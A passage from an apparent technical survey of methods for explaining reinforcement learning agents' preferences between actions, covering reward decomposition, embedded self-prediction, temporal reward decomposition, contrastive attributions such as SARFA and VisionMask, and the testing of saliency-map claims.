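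The grid, Cliffworld, contains gold, two treasures, cliffs and a monster. Over five training runs, drDQN and the SARSA variant both learned the optimal policy, and their components were almost exactly correct by the end. The objection to SARSA therefore made little difference in this environment. HRA failed. In the cell directly below a treasure, its agent kept moving right into a wall when it should have moved up to collect the treasure and end the game. The gold component predicted that the agent could still collect some gold after moving right, and the treasure component predicted that it would also get the treasure. The total for moving right was therefore always higher than for moving up, and the agent never collected either.

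### The smallest sufficient set of reasons

Once an agent has component values, Juozapaitis and colleagues explain its preference for action a₁ over a₂ by subtracting one set from the other. The result is the reward difference explanation, or RDX:

Δ_c = Q_c(s,a₁) − Q_c(s,a₂)

A positive difference is a reason for a₁ and a negative one is a reason for a₂. Imagine a vehicle that prefers Left to Right, with six reward components:

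| Reward component | Left minus Right |
|---|---|
| Crash penalty | +5 |
| Travel time | +4 |
| Passenger comfort | +1 |
| Fuel cost | −4 |
| Lane penalty | −2 |
| Tyre wear | −1 |

The +5 means that the vehicle expects to lose 5 fewer points to crashes if it goes Left. The gains add up to 10 and the losses to 7, so the vehicle prefers Left by 3 points.

Six bars are easy to read, but an agent with twenty components would produce twenty. The minimal sufficient explanation, or MSX, keeps only the reasons that are needed to establish the preference. It starts from the total of the losses:

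d = 4 + 2 + 1 = 7

The positive part, MSX⁺, is the smallest set of gains that adds up to more than *d*. No single gain is enough. The crash penalty and travel time together give 9, and no other pair exceeds 7, so MSX⁺ is {+5, +4}. A program can find the set by adding gains from the largest down until their sum exceeds *d*.

The negative part, MSX⁻, shows why all the gains in MSX⁺ are necessary. To find it, we remove the smallest gain in MSX⁺ and add up the rest:

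v = (5 + 4) − 4 = 5

MSX⁻ is then the smallest set of losses whose total size is greater than *v*. Fuel alone comes to 4, and adding tyre wear brings the total to 5, which equals *v* but does not exceed it. Fuel and the lane penalty come to 6, so MSX⁻ is {−4, −2}. If travel time had not favoured Left, these two losses would have outweighed the 5 points from the crash penalty.

The vehicle's explanation now has four bars instead of six. The four happen to add up to the true preference of 3 because the two omitted bars, +1 and −1, cancel. In other cases the remaining bars can add up to more or less than the preference, so the MSX shows which action the agent prefers but not by how much.

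If every difference is positive, Juozapaitis and colleagues report an empty MSX, which means the agent predicts a₁ to be better in every respect. But their formula requires the gains to add up to more than 0 here, and an empty set adds up to 0, so a program that followed the formula literally would return the largest gain instead.

The size of an MSX also depends on how the designer divides the reward. Suppose the designer splits the crash penalty into a penalty for hitting cars and a penalty for hitting walls, each with a difference of +2.5. The largest gains are now 4, 2.5 and 2.5, and the MSX must include all three to exceed 7. The vehicle's predictions and preference haven't changed, but travel time has become the largest reason for going Left.

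### What the components showed about a lunar lander

Juozapaitis and colleagues also trained agents on Lunar Lander, a simulation in which an agent fires a rocket's engines to land on a pad. The agent gains 100 points for a safe landing and loses 100 for a crash. It also loses points for using fuel and receives shaping rewards, extra rewards that designers add to make learning easier. In Lunar Lander, these depend on the rocket's speed, angle and distance from the pad, and on whether its legs touch the ground.

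The drDQN agent learned to land safely and consistently. Near the pad, the researchers expected the crash penalty to matter most in its decisions. But when they compared firing the main engine with doing nothing, the MSX consisted mainly of the shaping rewards for speed and distance. They found the same pattern at most other decision points and concluded that the shaping rewards almost entirely governed the policy.

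The differences do not support so strong a conclusion. If a good agent can do nothing for one moment and then recover by following its usual policy, it will land safely after either action. The landing and crash components will then be nearly equal for both actions and cancel in the RDX, however large they are. The bars correctly show that the choice between these two actions depended on the shaping rewards, but the agent might still fly differently without the crash penalty. Retraining it without that penalty would test this.

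The components also explained why HRA's lander crashed. Shortly before one crash, HRA preferred doing nothing to firing the main engine because its components predicted that doing nothing would bring lower penalties for fuel, speed and instability. Ending the flight quickly avoided those penalties.

Some of HRA's values were impossible, because components that could only receive penalties had large positive values. The researchers traced the problem to Adam, the algorithm that adjusted the network's weights. Early in training, Adam could produce small positive values, which later updates used as targets, amplifying the error. This would have been much harder to spot from the total alone, because a positive total is not suspicious in itself.

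### Explaining a preference through other predictions

Some rewards do not split into useful parts. In Cart Pole, where an agent moves a cart to balance a pole, the reward is 1 point per step until the pole falls or the cart leaves the track. In the strategy game Tug of War, the reward is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions* (Lin, Lam and Fern, 2020) lets the designer choose other quantities for the agent to predict, such as energy use or changes in altitude.

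The designer supplies a list of features F(s,a), each a number that the program can record at every step. A generalized value function, or GVF, predicts their discounted future totals under the agent's policy:

Q_F(s,a) = expected value of F₀ + γF₁ + γ²F₂ + …

It would be possible to train GVFs alongside any agent and compare their predictions for two actions. But the differences might have nothing to do with the agent's choice, because its Q-values might not depend on those predictions. Lin and colleagues close this gap with a design called embedded self-prediction, or ESP. An ESP agent computes its Q-values from the GVF predictions alone:

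Q(s,a) = C(Q_F(s,a))

Here C is a second neural network, the combining network. Reward decomposition is a special case in which the features are the reward components and C adds them up.

The design is circular because the policy depends on the predictions, which in turn depend on the policy. Lin and colleagues handle this by training the two networks with separate targets. The GVF network learns from the recorded features and its own predictions for the agent's best next action. The combining network learns from the reward, as in an ordinary DQN, and treats the GVF predictions as fixed inputs. Training on the reward therefore can't pull the GVF network's outputs away from the quantities they are labeled as predicting.

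Lin and colleagues proved that a tabular version converges to the optimal policy and to arbitrarily accurate GVFs. The proof requires features that determine the value and long enough gaps between target updates. It is an open question whether convergence also holds if the targets change at every step.

### Dividing the preference among the predictions

If the combining network were a weighted sum, each feature's contribution to the preference would be its weight times the difference in its predicted total between the two actions. For other networks, Lin and colleagues use integrated gradients, an attribution method that averages a network's gradient along a line from a baseline. Here the line runs from the baseline, the GVF predictions for the foil, to the predictions for the fact.

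For example, suppose that a vehicle's combining network multiplies its chance of arriving by the battery charge it will have left. For Left, these are 0.9 and 10, which gives a value of 9. For Right, they are 0.5 and 12, which gives 6. The contributions to the 3-point preference are as follows:

| Prediction | Left | Right | Difference | Average gradient | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
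| Chance of arriving | 0.9 | 0.5 | +0.4 | 11 | +4.4 |
| Charge left | 10 | 12 | −2 | 0.7 | −1.4 |

The gradient for the chance of arriving is the charge, which averages 11 along the line between the two actions. The gradient for the charge is the chance of arriving, which averages 0.7. The chance of arriving contributes 4.4 and the charge contributes −1.4, for a total of 3. An MSX would include only the chance of arriving, since 4.4 is greater than 1.4.

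This use of integrated gradients doesn't require choosing between a black screen and some other baseline, because the user already chose the foil when asking the question. The line between the two actions' predictions can still pass through combinations that no available action would produce.

Lin and colleagues call an explanation sound if the weights W and the differences Δ_F account for the whole preference:

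Q(s,a) − Q(s,b) = W · Δ_F(s,a,b)

The weights from integrated gradients always satisfy this condition, apart from small errors in computing the average, but many other weights do too. In the example, weights of 7.5 for the chance of arriving and 0 for the charge also give 0.4 × 7.5 = 3, although the charge affects the vehicle's values. Soundness guarantees only that the contributions add up to the agent's actual preference. The reasons for dividing the preference this way come from the other properties of integrated gradients.

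### How well embedded self-prediction worked

Requiring an agent to base every decision on a short list of predictions might make it perform worse. Lin and colleagues compared ESP with two ordinary DQNs, training each agent 10 times from different random starting points. One DQN had the same layers as the ESP agent, but its middle layers weren't trained to predict the features. The other connected the combining network directly to the raw input.

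In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, the agents' performance was statistically indistinguishable near the end of training, and they needed about the same amount of experience. In Tug of War, the ESP agents did at least as well as the DQNs. An ESP agent with 17 features won nearly all its games and learned more steadily than one with 131 features.

The DQN with the same layers as ESP never learned to play Tug of War when its middle layer had only 17 units, probably because the layer was too narrow. With 131 units it learned, though more slowly than ESP. The DQN without the narrow layer is therefore the fairer comparison. ESP's good results are plausible in a game where the only reward comes at the end, since the features give the agent something to learn from after every turn.

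The researchers also checked the predictions at several points during training. They took states the current agent had visited, tried every action in each, and simulated the agent's play from there to measure the true totals of the features. The average squared error was small by the end of training in all three environments. In Cart Pole, the error started low because early agents failed almost at once, leaving little future to predict, and it rose sharply before falling.

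Many of the explanations agreed with common sense. In one Lunar Lander state, the rocket was falling fast and rotating clockwise, and the agent preferred the main engine to the left engine, which would have worsened the rotation. The MSX for this preference contained only the prediction of a safe landing. The MSX comparing the main engine with doing nothing contained only the prediction about speed.

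In Cart Pole, the explanations revealed a flaw in the agent. With the cart near the right end of the track, the agent preferred to push left, mainly because of the cart's position. Lin and colleagues then reversed the sign of every number in the state, which put the cart near the left end. The agent should have pushed right, but it still pushed left, and the reason in the MSX was now the pole's angle. They concluded that the agent hadn't learned how important the left boundary was, presumably because it had seldom been in danger there during training.

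The researchers constructed the mirrored state but tested the accuracy of the predictions on states the agent had reached in its own play, so the predictions may have been less accurate at the left edge. This does not undermine the diagnosis, because the explanation describes the predictions behind the choice even if they are wrong, and bad predictions could have caused the mistake.

The error in Tug of War was more complicated. Each player has a base in a top lane and another in a bottom lane, and spends money on buildings that produce three types of soldier. A player wins by destroying either of the opponent's bases. Twelve of the agent's 17 features record the damage each type of soldier does to each of the four bases, and the other five describe how the game ends.

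In the game that the researchers examined, the agent faced an opponent it had not trained against. A large force was attacking in the bottom lane, and the agent had enough money to defend itself. It bought a single building for Banelings, one of the three types of soldier, and lost its bottom base. Lin and colleagues compared this action with buying more buildings in the same lane. The agent predicted that the larger purchase would defend the bottom lane better. But it also predicted that its own Banelings would do more damage in the top lane if it saved the money, and this outweighed the better defense.

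From the Q-values alone, an engineer would know only that the agent had ranked the actions wrongly. The explanation shows that the agent was too optimistic about the top lane. On further analysis, Lin and colleagues found that the agent had probably never lost to such an attack in training, and they suggest training it against more varied opponents.

### Contrasting when the reward arrives

Two actions can also differ in when their rewards arrive. *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a drone that can go down and collect four coins worth 1 point each, one after another, or go up and find a treasure chest worth 4 points at the end. With a discount factor of 0.95, the Q-values are 3.52 for down and 3.26 for up.

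Their method, temporal reward decomposition, replaces each Q-value with a list of the discounted rewards the agent expects at each step:

| Route | Now | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Down | 0 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 3.52 |
| Up | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.26 | 3.26 |
| Down minus up | 0 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 | −2.45 | 0.26 |

Both routes earn 4 points before discounting, so the drone goes down only because it would reach the coins sooner. Splitting the expected reward into coins and treasure would show that the routes lead to different prizes, but not that the drone chooses between them because of timing.

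The network predicts the next *N* rewards and puts all later rewards into one final entry. Each entry can also cover several steps, so the network can look further ahead without adding outputs. For example, 6 entries of five steps each cover the same 30 steps as 30 entries of one step. In training, the target for each entry comes from the entry before it in the next state's list, because a reward five steps away now will be four steps away after the next move. Towers and colleagues found that training on the total alone did not produce correct entries, which makes sense because many different lists have the same total.

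They applied the method to DQNs that had already learned to play Atari games. A new network with the longer output learned from the old agent's recorded experience and its choices, and then continued by playing. In tests with 25 predicted rewards, the new agents scored slightly higher than the old ones:

| Game | Original agent | Retrained agent |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 386.9 | 399.0 |
| Space Invaders | 1,324 | 1,444 |
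| Ms. Pac-Man | 2,433 | 2,756 |

The new agents had also trained for several million more steps, so their higher scores don't show that the decomposition itself helps, though they suggest it does little harm. Training ran about 10% slower, at 248 steps per second instead of 274.

The agents used for explanations predicted 40 rewards. In Space Invaders, one agent predicted a reward every 8 or 9 steps, which matches how often it can shoot an alien. The first two predicted rewards were sharp peaks, while later ones spread over several steps, as expected if the agent was less certain about them. These agents learned from rewards clipped to between −1 and 1. If the only possible rewards are 0 and 1, an expected reward of 0.8 means that the agent estimates an 80% chance of scoring at that step.

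In the submarine game Seaquest, Towers and colleagues compared firing with doing nothing (though the figure's caption labels the actions Left and Right). The difference between the two lists of expected rewards spiked in favour of firing, then soon after in favour of waiting, and was close to zero after that. They inferred that if the agent didn't fire now, it would fire a moment later and collect the same reward. A user who saw only a small gap between the Q-values couldn't tell this short delay from a choice between two quite different plans.

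A saliency map can also show which parts of the input affect a timed prediction. In Breakout, the map for the reward one step away highlighted the ball, while the map for the reward 40 steps away gave more weight to the bricks. A map for the whole Q-value would have mixed these two patterns.

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (Ruggeri, Russo and Inam, 2025) applies the same idea to future outcomes in general. Its method predicts the expected outcome at each future step, up to a fixed horizon, for the agent's preferred action and for worse ones. A user can then compare two predicted futures step by step.

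### What designers have to provide

Each of these methods needs more preparation than a saliency map.

| Method | What the designer chooses | New training |
|---|---|---|
| Reward decomposition | Meaningful components that add up to the reward | A Q-value for each component of each action |
| Embedded self-prediction | Features whose future totals are enough to determine the value | A GVF network and a combining network |
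| Temporal reward decomposition | The number of future steps and how to group them | A longer output for each action, which can learn from an existing agent |

Hand-made features are controversial in deep learning because much of its appeal is that networks learn their own. Lin and colleagues reply that the features often exist already, and that experts can usually supply the rest with reasonable effort. In their tests, they took most features from the variables that describe the state or define the reward, and added a few that record how an episode ended. They also argue that without such features, explanations must rely on highlighted pixels, which people have to interpret for themselves. This reply is convincing for simulators and industrial controllers, where the variables have names, but weaker for an agent whose only input is camera images, because someone must then build a detector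 for each feature.

A contrast also needs a foil, an action to compare with the one the agent took. An Atari agent with six actions has only five possible foils, but a Tug of War agent can have thousands. Comparing the chosen action with an obviously bad one will produce a true but uninteresting explanation. Lin and colleagues learned most from comparisons with actions that a sensible player would have taken instead.

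Newer work reduces some of these drawbacks. Saulières found ten works up to 2024 that explain an action by its expected reward, and eight of them use reward decomposition. One of the eight applies the RDX to a robot that works alongside people, comparing two robot speeds on four types of reward. *Explainable AI for Next-Generation Wireless Physical Layer* (2026) includes the RDX and the MSX among explanation tools for wireless networks.

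*TalkToAgent* (2025) automates the choice of components. It prompts a language model with the Python code of the reward function to identify the meaningful parts and rewrite the function so that it returns each part separately. The system then splits a Q-value by both component and time. A programmer can easily check that the parts add up to the original reward, but a person still has to judge whether their names describe them accurately.

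Some agents may soon make component predictions for reasons other than explanation. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains one agent to serve users who weigh several objectives differently. Its critic estimates a separate state value for each objective, and the training method applies the user's weights only at a late stage. In the paper's experiments, combining the objectives early shrank the advantage signal by up to 65%. An RDX would still need Q-values or advantages for each objective, because a state value doesn't distinguish between actions.

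One can also leave a trained agent unchanged and learn its component values afterwards. For any fixed policy, the correct component values add up to the correct Q-value, so the learned values can show what the policy's actions are expected to bring. But the agent chose its action using its own network's estimates, which may be wrong. If the network overestimates the value of Left, accurate component values could give Right the higher total. They would then show that going Left was a mistake, but not which part of the network's estimate caused it.

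## Crediting the inputs for the preference between two actions

Reward components can explain a preference, but someone has to define them and usually train the agent differently. An attribution can explain the preference without components if its target is the difference Q(s,a) − Q(s,b) instead of a single Q-value. It then gives the amount by which each input feature raised or lowered the agent's preference for *a* over *b*.

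The case for explaining the preference between two actions is that much of a Q-value may have nothing to do with the choice. If the state value V(s), which all actions share, is large, the features that affect it can dominate the attribution of every Q-value. Beechey and colleagues observe that a feature value tends to get positive credit for a predicted return if it also appears in high-return states. Such a feature value is a reason to expect a good result but does not necessarily favor any particular action.

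*Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma et al., 2019) gives an example in which the chess program Stockfish moves a white bishop to a square where it traps Black's rook and queen. White's queen has no part in this tactic. But removing it from the board greatly changes the value of the position and of the move, so two earlier kinds of saliency map mark it as important.

A network can also separate the shared part itself. The network in *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* has one stream of layers for the state value and another for the advantages, which allows a separate gradient map for each. According to *Maximum Entropy Dueling Network Architecture in Atari Domain* (2021), the maps for the racing game Enduro show the value stream responding to the road ahead and the advantage stream responding when a crash is imminent. *Counterfactual Quotient Models* describes a way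 to train a network on the differences alone. A simulator copies a state, tries a different first action in each copy, and reuses the same random events and later actions in every copy. Subtracting the average result removes what the copies share, and the network learns to predict the rest.

### Subtracting one attribution from another

An ordinary Q-network needs no such changes. Let φᵢ(f) be the credit that feature *i* gets for an output *f*, and let D be the preference Q(s,a) − Q(s,b). Shapley values and integrated gradients are both linear, so

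φᵢ(D) = φᵢ(Q(s,a)) − φᵢ(Q(s,b))

For integrated gradients, this holds because the gradient of a difference is the difference of the gradients, and both attributions average their gradients along the same line. For Shapley values, the payoff of each subset of features is an output or an average of outputs, so the payoff for D is the payoff for *a* minus the payoff for *b*. The Shapley formula uses the same weights for D, *a* and *b*.

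This is why subtracting Right's credits from Left's gave the correct split of the preference in the vehicle example. Left's credits for fuel and obstacle were (10, 2) and Right's were (10, −2), so the difference was (0, 4).

Both attributions must use the same baseline. Suppose we measure Q(Left) from an empty tank but Q(Right) from a half-full one. Fuel then gets 10 points for Left and 5 for Right, so subtraction wrongly credits it with 5 points of the preference. The attributions add up to 9 points, although the preference is 4.

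Even with a shared baseline, the credits add up to the preference in the current state minus the preference at the baseline. If Left were worth 1 extra point in every state, the vehicle's preference would be 5 and the credits would still total 4. The remaining point is the vehicle's preference for Left at the baseline.

Subtraction also takes little computation. For an agent with six actions, six attributions are enough to explain all 15 pairs. But subtraction removes only what the two actions share, and the problem of missing features remains. If a preference depends only on a camera and a radar always agrees with it, conditional Shapley values still give the radar half the credit.

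### Why squared scores don't subtract

The blur method of Greydanus and colleagues squares each change in the network's output, which discards the sign. The table shows the same kind of score for the vehicle's Q-values, computed by setting one feature at a time to 0.

| Feature set to 0 | Drop in Q(Left) | Drop in Q(Right) | Half the squared drop for Left, minus the same for Right | Half the squared drop in the preference |
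|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel | 10 | 10 | 50 − 50 = 0 | 0 |
| Obstacle | 2 | −2 | 2 − 2 = 0 | 8 |

Clearing the obstacle lowers Q(Left) by 2 and raises Q(Right) by 2. The squared changes are equal, so subtracting one from the other gives the obstacle no credit, even though the preference depends only on the obstacle. Subtracting the changes before squaring gives the obstacle credit, but the score doesn't show which action the obstacle favours. Another method, which Puri and colleagues attribute to Iyer and colleagues, uses the signed change in one Q-value. Those scores can be subtracted without either problem, although they don't necessarily add up to the whole preference.

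### A uniqueness result from argumentation

Subtraction is a convenient way to combine two attributions, and in *Contrastive Explanations in Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Frameworks*, Yin, Potyka and colleagues (2026) prove that it is the only way under certain assumptions. They study graphs in which arguments support or attack one another. Each argument has a starting score between 0 and 1, and a fixed rule adjusts it according to the argument's supporters and attackers. In their medical example, symptoms support or attack diagnoses, which support or attack treatments. A patient might ask why antiviral therapy ended up with a higher score than antibiotics.

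The theorem covers a broad class of such rules and makes five assumptions:

- An argument's credit for the contrast depends only on its separate credits for the two options.
- Adding an argument with no connections changes no existing credits, and the new argument gets none.
- Swapping the two options reverses the sign of the credit.
- If an argument has credit *x* for the first option and none for the second, its credit for the contrast is *x*.
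- The credit for *a* over *b* equals the credit for *a* over *c* plus the credit for *c* over *b*.

These lead to subtraction. Suppose an argument has credit *x* for *a* and *y* for *b*, and we add an option *c* that nothing influences. The argument's credit is then *x* for *a* over *c* and −*y* for *c* over *b*, so its credit for *a* over *b* must be *x* − *y*.

The same algebra would work for an agent if we imagined an extra action with a constant Q-value. But the theorem is about argument graphs, where treatments can attack each other and the Shapley version must correct for those attacks. An agent's actions are outputs and receive no credit, so the Shapley version for an agent needs no such correction. The most disputable assumption is that only the two separate credits matter, since a feature's effect on the other actions might matter too.

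Yin and colleagues also tested contrastive credits on a bias they had added to the data. They used records of 5,278 defendants labelled as having a low, medium or high risk of reoffending. Before training a small neural network on the records, they raised the labels of about 70% of the African-American defendants in the low and medium groups. For one such defendant, changing only the race changed the network's prediction from medium to low. Of the eight features, race had the smallest gradient credit for the medium score (−0.0175) but the largest for the preference for medium over low (0.2764).

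A likely reason is that the new labels moved people both into and out of the medium group, so race had little net effect on that score. Across 141 defendants whose prediction changed in the same way, the average rank of race rose from 5.16 to 2.62. The researchers selected cases where race was known to matter, so the test shows that contrastive credits can find a hidden influence, but not how often they would indicate one that isn't there.

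### Counterfactual Shapley Values

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning*, apply Shapley values to differences between an agent's actions. In one version of their Counterfactual Shapley Values, the payoff for a subset of features C is

v(C) = Q_C(s,a*) − Q_C(s,a)

where *a*\* is the best action and Q_C comes from an agent trained with only the features in C. Another version averages the difference over the alternative actions.

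Shi and colleagues' first test is a nine-cell grid where the best move is always to the right. In the top-left corner, the row and column get credits of 3.2 and 7.8 for moving right, and 3.2 and 5.8 for moving up. For the difference between the two moves, the row gets 0 and the column gets 2. Apart from rounding, all their results for this grid equal the differences between the ordinary credits, as linearity requires, although they present the payoff as new.

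However, the credits in this test go to the row and column of the next cell, not to the agent's current input, because this version compares the state values of the cells the two moves lead to. Moving up runs into a wall and leaves the agent in the corner, while moving right changes only the column, so the column gets all the credit. Moving down changes the row, so the row also counts when down is the alternative. The preference is still 2 points, but the credits become −1.1 for the row and 3.1 for the column.

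The results for a taxi game are harder to interpret. The taxi has reached the passenger's destination, and the best action is to drop the passenger off. The average credits are −1.3 and −0.4 for the taxi's two coordinates, −0.02 for the passenger's location and 0.2 for the destination. Shi and colleagues conclude that the destination is crucial because it alone has positive credit. They recommend using Q-values in complex environments like this one. Credits for Q-values should add up to a positive number because dropping off has the highest value, but these add up to about −1.5. The credits therefore either contain an error or measure something else.

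The method also takes a lot of computation, because *n* features require agents for 2ⁿ subsets. In a small Minesweeper game, the researchers treated all the known squares as one feature. Beechey and colleagues also warned that the agents trained on subsets may not resemble the original agent.

### SARFA

Puri and colleagues designed SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution) to leave out features like the white queen. SARFA removes a piece from a chessboard or blurs part of an Atari image, then makes a two-part comparison of the Q-values before and after the change.

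The first part, specificity, measures whether the change affects the chosen action *â* more than the others. A softmax function turns the Q-values into positive shares that add up to 1:

P(s,â) = exp(Q(s,â)) / Σ exp(Q(s,a))

Δp = P(s,â) − P(s′,â)

Here *s*′ is the changed state. If removing the queen lowers every Q-value by the same amount, the shares stay the same and Δp is 0.

The second part, relevance, measures whether the change alters the other actions' values relative to one another. SARFA leaves out *â* and computes the remaining actions' shares before and after the change. The Kullback–Leibler divergence D_KL, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, then gives

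K = 1 / (1 + D_KL)

which is 1 if those shares stay the same and approaches 0 as they change more. The final score is the harmonic mean of the two parts, which is low if either part is low:

S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp)

For the vehicle, emptying the tank leaves the gap between Left and Right at 4, so fuel scores 0. Removing the obstacle lowers Left's share from 0.98 to 0.50. With only one other action, K is 1, so the obstacle scores 0.65. SARFA therefore correctly credits the obstacle.

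With more than two actions, the relevance term K can lower the score of the feature that best answers a contrastive question. Suppose another vehicle can also go Straight, and an obstacle blocks Right. Its Q-values are 5 for Left, 3 for Straight and 1 for Right. Clearing the obstacle raises Right to 5 and changes nothing else. The obstacle is the entire reason for preferring Left to Right, but clearing it also changes the relative values of Straight and Right. This lowers K to 0.40, which gives the obstacle a score of 0.40 instead of the 0.57 it would have if K were 1.

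The same thing happens with a black pawn in the position with the trapped queen. Removing the pawn doesn't affect the value of Stockfish's bishop move, but it makes a different bishop move more attractive. Puri and colleagues want the pawn to score low because it is irrelevant to the move Stockfish played. That makes sense for explaining why the move works, but the pawn may be the best explanation of why Stockfish didn't play the other bishop move.

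The main automated test of SARFA used 100 chess puzzles with one correct move each. Three strong players marked the pieces that mattered for each move, and a majority vote decided which pieces counted as important. SARFA matched these choices better than the two earlier methods, with an area under the curve of 0.92, meaning that a randomly chosen important piece had about a 92% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen unimportant one. Combining SARFA's two parts with a harmonic mean worked better than using either part alone, and better than using their ordinary average, their geometric mean or the smaller of the two. SARFA's maps also helped chess players solve puzzles.

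The puzzles test whether the maps agree with human experts, who marked what mattered for the correct move, not what Stockfish's calculation depended on. In addition, Stockfish 10 is a search program with a hand-designed evaluation, not a deep reinforcement learning agent. The researchers produced maps for such agents playing chess, Go and Atari games, but only as examples.

Puri and colleagues acknowledge several limits. SARFA only removes information, so it can't credit an empty square, although open lines often matter in chess. Some removals produce impossible states. SARFA also tests features one at a time, so if either of two pieces is enough to guard a square, removing one may change nothing, and then neither gets credit.

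### The effect of the reward scale

SARFA's softmax has another drawback, which is that its scores depend on the units of the reward. The vehicle's Q-values of 12 and 8 give Left a share of

1 / (1 + exp(−4)) = 0.98

Dividing every reward by ten makes the Q-values 1.2 and 0.8, and Left's share falls to 0.60. An agent that always takes the action with the highest Q-value would behave as before. But clearing the obstacle now lowers Left's share by only 0.10, and the obstacle's score drops from 0.65 to 0.18.

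Larger rewards cause the opposite problem. If we multiply the original rewards by ten, the gap between the actions grows to 40 points and Left's share is almost exactly 1. A feature that accounted for half of that gap would score close to 0, because the share is still almost 1 when the gap is 20. With only two actions, rescaling can't reverse the order of two features' scores, but with more actions it can, because K changes too.

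Attributing the difference directly avoids this problem. The obstacle's credit falls from 4 points to 0.4, but the obstacle still accounts for the whole preference. SARFA could divide the Q-values by a constant before applying the softmax, but someone would have to choose the constant. The problem doesn't arise with the raw scores of an actor-critic policy, because the agent itself uses a softmax to turn them into probabilities.

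### VisionMask

In *Why the Agent Made that Decision*, Zuo, Khan and colleagues (2024) train a second neural network to produce the saliency maps. Their method, VisionMask, takes a game image and outputs one mask for each action, with a value between 0 and 1 for every pixel. A masked image keeps the pixels with high values and replaces the others with the game's background. The mask network learns from the agent's responses, while the agent stays fixed.

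Let zᵢⱼ be the agent's raw score for action *j* when it receives the image masked for action *i*. If the agent originally chose action *a*, training reduces two losses, apart from a constant factor:

L₁ = −log [ exp(zₐₐ) / Σⱼ exp(zₐⱼ) ]

L₂ = −log [ exp(zₐₐ) / Σᵢ exp(zᵢₐ) ]

The first term is low if the mask for *a* makes the agent prefer *a* to the other actions. The second is low if the agent's score for *a* is higher under that mask than under the masks for other actions. Another term is low if the agent has no preference when it receives only the pixels the mask leaves out. A final term controls the mask's size, since a mask that kept the whole image would otherwise do well.

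Zuo and colleagues compared VisionMask with five other methods in six environments. The table gives the percentage of test images for which the agent chose the same action after masking. Explainer, a method for image classifiers, also learns its masks but treats all the alternatives as a single group.

| Environment | SARFA | Explainer | VisionMask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super Mario Bros | 16.9 | 92.2 | 95.9 |
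| Enduro | 27.9 | 90.2 | 98.7 |
| Seaquest | 44.8 | 95.3 | 99.6 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 42.4 | 97.6 | 98.7 |
| VizDoom | 76.1 | 84.2 | 87.8 |
| Highway driving | 97.6 | 95.0 | 98.1 |

The large gaps between VisionMask and SARFA are weak evidence of which gives the better explanation. VisionMask's first loss directly rewards masks that preserve the agent's action, while SARFA scores each part of the image separately and doesn't search for a set of pixels that is sufficient by itself. For a similar reason, *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (2021) left out a common test that removes the most important pixels first. The test's procedure was too similar to the way the methods create their maps.

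Explainer is a fairer comparison, and VisionMask beat it by 1.1 to 8.5 percentage points. Zuo and colleagues attribute the improvement to contrasting the actions. This is plausible, but the two methods also differ in other ways, and none of the researchers' tests removed only the contrast from VisionMask. VisionMask also did better than all five methods when pixels were added in order of importance. When pixels were removed in that order, it came first in every environment except Super Mario Bros.

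In one Super Mario Bros image, Mario moved left and the mask highlighted a Piranha Plant. When the researchers removed the plant, the agent chose to jump right. This is good evidence that the plant affected the decision. But the mask contrasts moving left with all the other actions together, so it doesn't show how much each object on the screen contributed to the preference for moving left over jumping right. To find that, we would still have to attribute the difference between the two actions' values to the objects.

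### Inputs without consequences

Even a perfect attribution of the difference between two actions shows only which inputs produce it, not the consequences that make one action better. In one of Puri and colleagues' chess positions, Stockfish sacrifices its queen, and SARFA highlights the queen, a rook and a bishop. The sacrifice works because Black's king must capture the queen, after which the rook gives checkmate while the bishop guards the king's escape square. The researchers supplied that sequence from their knowledge of chess, and a beginner could see the three highlighted pieces without working it out.

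Embedded self-prediction avoids this problem by dividing the preference among predicted outcomes instead of inputs. An agent with reward components could divide it both ways, because linearity also applies to each component. If the vehicle's 4-point preference for Left consisted of 3 points from the crash penalty and 1 from travel time, we could attribute each part to the inputs separately. The obstacle would get 3 points for its effect on the expected crash penalty and 1 for its effect on the expected travel time.

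## Does an attribution show what the agent relies on?

Dividing credit among an agent's inputs is useful only if the agent relies on the inputs that get the credit. People who use saliency maps usually assume that it does. When a map of the game Breakout highlights a gap in the wall of bricks, they conclude that the agent is aiming at the gap. Critics answer that the map shows only that the network's output is sensitive to those pixels. They regard the aiming as the viewer's interpretation, which often nobody has tested or could say how to test.

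The two sides are sometimes arguing about different problems, because a map can mislead people in two ways. It can highlight a region that doesn't affect what the agent does. It can also highlight the right region while the viewer misunderstands why that region matters.

### Testing the stories

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, first reviewed 90 papers. In just 11 of them, they found 46 claims about agents with saliency maps as evidence. In all 46, researchers treated the highlighted areas as the agent's focus, and in 40 they also explained what the agent was doing. Only three of the claims had further experimental evidence. For one of these, researchers placed an extra pellet beside a route that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had followed in training. The agent ignored the pellet and kept to its route, which supported the claim that it had memorized where to go.

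Eight of the untested claims are by Greydanus and colleagues, including their account of the Pong agent's precise sequence of moves. Some claims may be untestable. One paper on Seaquest claimed that its agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy, and Atrey and colleagues see no clear way to disprove such a claim.

They recommend a fixed form for these claims: the map highlights X, so the agent has learned R, which produces behaviour B. They then tested three claims of this form on agents trained with A2C, a close relative of A3C. The games ran in Toybox, a reimplementation of Atari games that lets a researcher change the game's state, for instance by moving an enemy, and then draws a normal picture of the new state. For each experiment they made three kinds of map: gradient maps, blur maps, and object maps, which are made by painting over one object at a time in the background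 colour.

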